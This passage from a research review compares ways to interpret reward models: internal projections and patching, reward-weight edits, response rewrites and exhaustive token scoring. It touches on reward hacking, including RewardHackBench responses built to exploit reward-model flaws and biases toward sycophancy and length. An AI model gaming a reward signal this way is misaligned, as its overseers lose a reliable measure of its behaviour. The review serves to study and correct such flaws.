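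SARM's design did not reduce overall accuracy. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. It scored lower on the safety questions, at 91.3 against 94.2. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the trained features helped.

### Projections and patching effects

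Few developers would rebuild a reward model just to explain it, so it matters whether projections work on existing ones. Nadaf studied two, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, using about 695 preference pairs for each. According to the projections, most of the reward came from the last few MLPs. For every model and category analyzed, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs.

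Nadaf then tested whether parts with large projections also had large effects under activation patching, which replaced each part's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected response. The study's main finding is that they did not, with average rank correlations of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

These two figures come from three pairs, not the 695. Patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes per pair, so Nadaf used only the first pair in each of three categories.

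| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf subtracts the patched score from the original, so helpful parts have a positive effect. The correlations compare the absolute values of both quantities, so no sign convention could affect them. The negative correlation means that parts with larger projections tended to have smaller patching effects. It doesn't show whether the two methods agreed on direction.

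Some disagreement about size is expected, because only patching includes a part's effects on later layers. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31, while the final MLP had the largest projection, at 5.60, but a patching effect close to zero. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late part but not an early one.

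That explanation can't be right for the final MLP, because only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after it. Replacing the MLP's output should change w · h by exactly the difference between its projections for the two responses. If 5.60 is that difference, as the library's description of attribution implies, the patching effect should also have been about 5.60 before rescaling. If 5.60 is the projection for the preferred response alone, the study compared one response's contribution with a difference between two responses.

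The way the library lines up the responses may explain this. It copies activations position by position until the shorter response ends. When the preferred response is longer, its last position keeps its original activations, and the reward is computed only from that position. Patching the final MLP would then have no effect, however large its projection.

The same procedure could exaggerate the effects of early layers. Patching the first MLP combines the embedding of one word with the MLP output for an unrelated word at the same position in the other response, a combination the model would never normally encounter. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between the two responses in helpfulness pairs. Part of the negative correlation may therefore come from the patching procedure.

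Another problem with the ArmoRM figures is that they can have the wrong sign. The model scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, but the library projects onto the average of the 19 directions. Suppose a part adds 1 to one objective and subtracts 0.5 from another. Its average contribution across the two is +0.25, but if the prompt gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its real contribution is −0.2.

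A search found no replication of this comparison and no version of it that kept the signs. The *reward-lens* project page gives the two averages but not the number of pairs, and recommends checking important claims with patching. This advice is reasonable if the two responses match word for word except for the feature in question, which requires carefully rewritten text.

### Concept directions and edited reward weights

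Nadaf also ran a test that kept the signs. For each of six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, the library built a steering vector from examples with and without the concept. It then added the vector at different strengths and measured the slope of the reward. In both models, all six slopes had the same sign as the concept's projection on the reward weights.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the library by default adds the direction at the last layer, where adding αv changes w · h by exactly α(w · v). The slope is therefore not an independent test of the projection. The Skywork results fit this explanation, since every slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding projection.

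The concept directions may also be unreliable. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet Skywork's reward rose along both, with slopes of +0.766 and +0.711. In two pairs of texts that differed in confidence, Skywork scored the more confident version lower. Both directions may also reflect something else, such as a difference in general quality between the two sets of examples.

Other researchers use the same weighted sum to correct reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and proposed a simple correction that developers can apply after training. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the reward weights to reduce such biases. The simplest edit of this kind, for a direction v of length 1, is

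w′ = w − (w · v)v

After the edit, moving the activations along v no longer changes the weighted sum. Like Pahde and colleagues' retraining, this edit works equally well with v and −v.

An analyst still needs the sign to know that the model rewards the unwanted behaviour. *HARVE* (2026) establishes this by using only examples where the reward model scores a response that exploits its flaws above a better one. It averages the change in activations from the better response to the exploitative one. Because the exploitative response gets the higher reward in every example, the average direction must have a positive projection on the reward weights.

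Removing a direction can also remove something useful that lies along it, so *HARVE* tests the edited model on categories the edit did not target. Such tests can't show whether a language model trained on the edited reward would also stop showing the unwanted behaviour, a question Nadaf raises.

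## Testing direction by rewriting the response

A projection gives the sign of one part's direct effect, but developers usually want to know how a behaviour affects the whole reward model's score. The most direct test is to change that behaviour in a response, keep everything else the same and score the response again. If adding a refusal takes the score from 2.0 to 1.4, the refusal lowered the reward by 0.6. This is an intervention effect, like the effect of removing the goal from a gridworld frame, and measuring it requires no access to the model's internals. However, it is hard to change one behaviour in a text without changing anything else.

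### Counting changes of preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had a language model rewrite responses along 15 preset attributes, including harmlessness, verbosity and avoiding the question. For each pair of responses, it made the higher-scoring one worse on an attribute or the lower-scoring one better. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

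In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its reward, but not below the other answer's. Changing the preferred answer's advice from practising with a friend to copying from a friend reverses the preference.

Jiang and colleagues measure a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute by how often rewrites that change the attribute reverse the model's preference between two responses. A reversal has a clear direction, because the preferred response must have lost reward or the other must have gained it, but a semifactual, which leaves the preference unchanged, can hide the direction. Suppose two responses score 3 and 1, and the rewriter makes the first more harmful. The rewrite counts as a semifactual whether the first response's score falls to 2, stays at 3 or rises to 5, because the model still prefers that response. A reward model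 that favours harmful content could therefore appear to ignore harm unless the analyst checked the individual scores.

### Adding and removing a behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, check the direction of every change. They train a language model, the explainer, to describe behaviours that might account for a reward model's preference between two responses. Each behaviour then faces two tests. A rewriter adds it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the reward:

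Δ_add = r(lower response with the behaviour added) − r(lower response) > 0

Δ_remove = r(higher response with the behaviour removed) − r(higher response) < 0

In one example, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scoring response raised its reward from 0.297 to 3.031. Moving the answer after the explanation in the higher-scoring response lowered its reward from 7.062 to 5.750, so the behaviour passed both tests.

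To train the explainers, He and colleagues first had them imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs. The explainers then proposed behaviours for another 4,000 pairs, and the researchers trained them to prefer the behaviours that passed both tests over those that did not. The researchers did this with three explainers, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, for each of three reward models. The table gives the percentage of behaviours that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three behaviours per pair.

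| Source of the behaviours | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from the 15 preset attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Explainers after the first stage | 31.8 to 33.0 | 25.5 to 27.7 | 35.9 to 39.9 |
| Explainers after both stages | 44.4 to 48.4 | 38.0 to 41.4 | 42.9 to 45.3 |

Learning from the test results helped every explainer, but more than half of the behaviours still failed at least one test. The explainers may also have learned to propose behaviours whose rewrites have helpful side effects. Using a different language model for the final rewrites reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

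The explainers did much better on a test of association. He et al. showed a language model both responses and one behaviour, and asked which response should score higher if only that behaviour mattered. Given behaviours from the fully trained explainers, the language model picked the response the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time. For FsfairX, the best explainer reached 91.6% on this test, while 48.4% of its behaviours passed both rewriting tests. The results can differ because a behaviour can be more evident in the higher-scoring response without being the reason for the higher score.

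### What a failed test means

These failure rates count both reversals and cases where the reward hardly changed, and He and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. The tests also set no minimum change for success, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 5. If rewrites moved the reward up or down at random, about half would pass each test and a quarter would pass both.

The behaviours GPT-4o proposed passed the adding test 46% to 50% of the time and the removing test 44% to 47% of the time, which looks no better than chance. However, some may have been counted as failures without any rewrite. The procedure first discards a behaviour unless it is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other, and the rewriter can also decline to make an edit. The published rates supposedly cover only valid behaviours, but GPT-4o's figures for Skywork and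 RM-Mistral correspond to 315 and 343 out of 900, the total number it proposed. Discarded behaviours therefore seem to count as failures.

That would help explain why so many behaviours passed both tests. If the two results were independent, only 20% to 23% of GPT-4o's behaviours would have passed both, instead of 35% to 38%. A large group that failed both tests automatically would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of good and bad explanations. Publishing the reward changes themselves would show which of these happened.

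A behaviour can also pass by luck, because almost any fluent addition might improve the poor response that the adding test starts from, and a clumsy edit might spoil the good response that the removing test starts from. He and colleagues compared the quality of their rewrites with that of random edits, but they don't report how often random edits would pass the reward tests.

They did check some of the signs another way, by training the reward models against apparent biases. To find these, they looked for behaviours that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human judgments. They found six for RM-Mistral, including padding, polished language, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two are close to opposites, yet the model appeared to reward both, as Nadaf's Skywork model did with confidence and hedging. The researchers inserted each bias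 into rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses that exploit flaws in reward models.

| Reward model | Original | Extra ordinary data | Same amount, half of it targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| Skywork | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |

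The targeted data helped in all three cases, as expected if the models had been rewarding these behaviours. But extra ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so the total gain is weaker evidence for the signs than it appears.

### Rewriting twice

Even a careful rewrite usually changes more than the behaviour being tested. In the cattle example, the lower-scoring response contradicted itself about whether cattle can fly. The new opening sentence put the answer first, but it also made the answer clear and correct, so the 2.7-point rise may be due more to correctness than to word order. Two language models gave these rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary, but a judge can't identify which incidental changes affect the reward model's score.

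Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for incidental changes by rewriting each response twice. The first rewrite changes the behaviour and the second changes it back. The researchers then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original's score. For a response that starts without the behaviour, the estimated effect is

δ = r(behaviour added) − r(behaviour added, then removed)

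For a response that starts with it, the estimate is

δ = r(behaviour removed, then added back) − r(behaviour removed)

Both rewrites have passed through the same language model, so its usual habits, such as correcting typos, should affect them equally and cancel out.

For example, suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 for a refusal, and the rewriter always tidies the prose, which adds 0.8.

| Version | Refuses | Tidied | Reward |
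|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | Yes | 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Second rewrite | No | Yes | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of +0.3, which has the wrong sign. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, −0.5.

Reber and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the reward. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, a review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Rewriting the review again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gave an effect of zero.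 Across the dataset, the false penalty from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The researchers prove that the method is right on average under two conditions. The incidental changes must not depend on which way the rewriter is changing the behaviour, and their effect on the reward must add to the other effects without interacting with them.

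Refusals would probably violate the first condition. Turning an answer into a refusal removes most of its content, while turning a refusal into an answer means inventing some. If the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of refusing would include the effect of length. An analyst might accept that because refusals are naturally short, but would need a separate test of whether the model penalises refusal itself. Reber and colleagues tested sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not refusal.

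### Whether the correction changed any signs

In the vowel experiment, the correction replaced a false negative effect with one near zero. For leading reward models on ordinary data, Reber and colleagues compare the double rewrite with a simple association, the difference in average reward between responses with and without an attribute. The association gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They describe these as differences in size, not reversals of direction.

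One model was designed to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. The double rewrites suggest that the length bias fell less than it first appeared, and that the changes may have made the model penalise complexity.

The appendix prints examples with the reward of each version, and there the correction did reverse some signs. For eight answers to everyday questions, comparing the original with one rewrite always gives length a positive effect. The double rewrite makes three of the eight effects negative:

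| Topic of the answer | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding in cricket and baseball | +0.0076 | −0.0075 |
| Wrapping things in aluminium foil | +0.0168 | −0.0087 |
| Users leaving the website Digg | +0.0238 | −0.0034 |

The average over all eight falls from +0.0188 to +0.0020 but stays positive. In ten examples about sentiment, two negative effects become positive and one positive effect becomes negative. These reversals show how easily the sign of one comparison can depend on the rewriter, but they don't establish the true sign for any single response, because the correction only has to be right on average.

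One of the sentiment examples is closer to an example of changing a refusal into an answer. The original response said that it didn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. When GPT-4o was told to make the response more positive, it explained the service instead, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite made the tone negative again but kept the explanation, and it scored 0.094. The apparent effect of sentiment fell from +0.031 to +0.014, because more than half of it had come from answering the question.

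### Scoring every one-token answer

All of these tests start with a behaviour that a person or language model proposed. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every possible one-token response to a question. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, often a word or part of one. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama models and 256,000 for Gemma models.

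A reward model learns only from comparisons, so its scores have no meaningful zero. The average score over tokens ranged from −30.4 for one model to +16.6 for another. The sign of a raw score therefore doesn't indicate approval, which only differences in score or rank can show.

Two models from the same developer ranked answers quite differently. The top answers for one included "love" and "wonder", while the other put "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in rejected training examples. If so, the models learned to penalize the words because of that association, as probably happened with web addresses in HH-RLHF.

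Changing one word of the prompt reversed the effect of sentiment. Positive words scored higher when the question was about the "best" thing ever, and negative words scored higher when it was about the "worst". A claim that a reward model favours positive language is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

However, the two rankings were not exact opposites. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible", which Christian and colleagues describe as a non-committal answer and a refusal. Comparing the prompts helps separate words that score highly because they fit the question from words that the model favours or penalises whichever prompt is used.

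The prompt's wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. Nine of the ten models responded more strongly to differences among positive words than among negative ones when given the "best" prompt, and five showed the opposite pattern when given the "worst" prompt. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators only for the better response may leave reward models less able to distinguish among bad responses, where safety matters most.

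Even a complete list of scores doesn't show which property of a word is responsible for its score. More common words scored higher in all ten models for the "best" prompt, but after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the relationship was significant in only two. For "worst", the number of models with a significant relationship rose from seven to eight after the same control. These associations across words need the same caution as associations across responses.

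Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had ranked thousands of things, people and concepts in pairs. The models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the human one. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'. The comparison is rough because the website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context. But those differences alone would not easily explain a gap this large.

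### Cost and coverage

Rewriting is cheap for a single behaviour. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. The cost rises with the number of behaviours. Jiang and colleagues need 30 rewrites for each pair to cover 15 attributes. A trained explainer can propose behaviours for a new pair in one pass, but more than half of its proposals fail, so someone still has to test them.

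Scoring every possible response requires no rewriter or hypothesis, but it quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token responses. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used gradients to suggest which tokens to swap and then scored the results. The highest-scoring answers they found to the "worst" prompt often avoided the question by calling it subjective, but this method can't guarantee finding the highest- or lowest-scoring response.

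Internal projections cover thousands of features at once, including ones nobody has named. Rewriting measures the effect on the final reward, but only for behaviours that someone thought to test. An explainer can suggest more behaviours, but its examples limit what it suggests. He and colleagues summarised RM-Mistral's preferences from 100 pairs, 80 of them from a general-purpose dataset, and found 15 recurring ones. The closest to refusal was a preference for pointing out risks and suggesting safer options. If none of the sampled responses refuses a dangerous request, nothing in the examples would lead the explainer to propose refusal, and the sign of refusal's effect on the reward remains untested.
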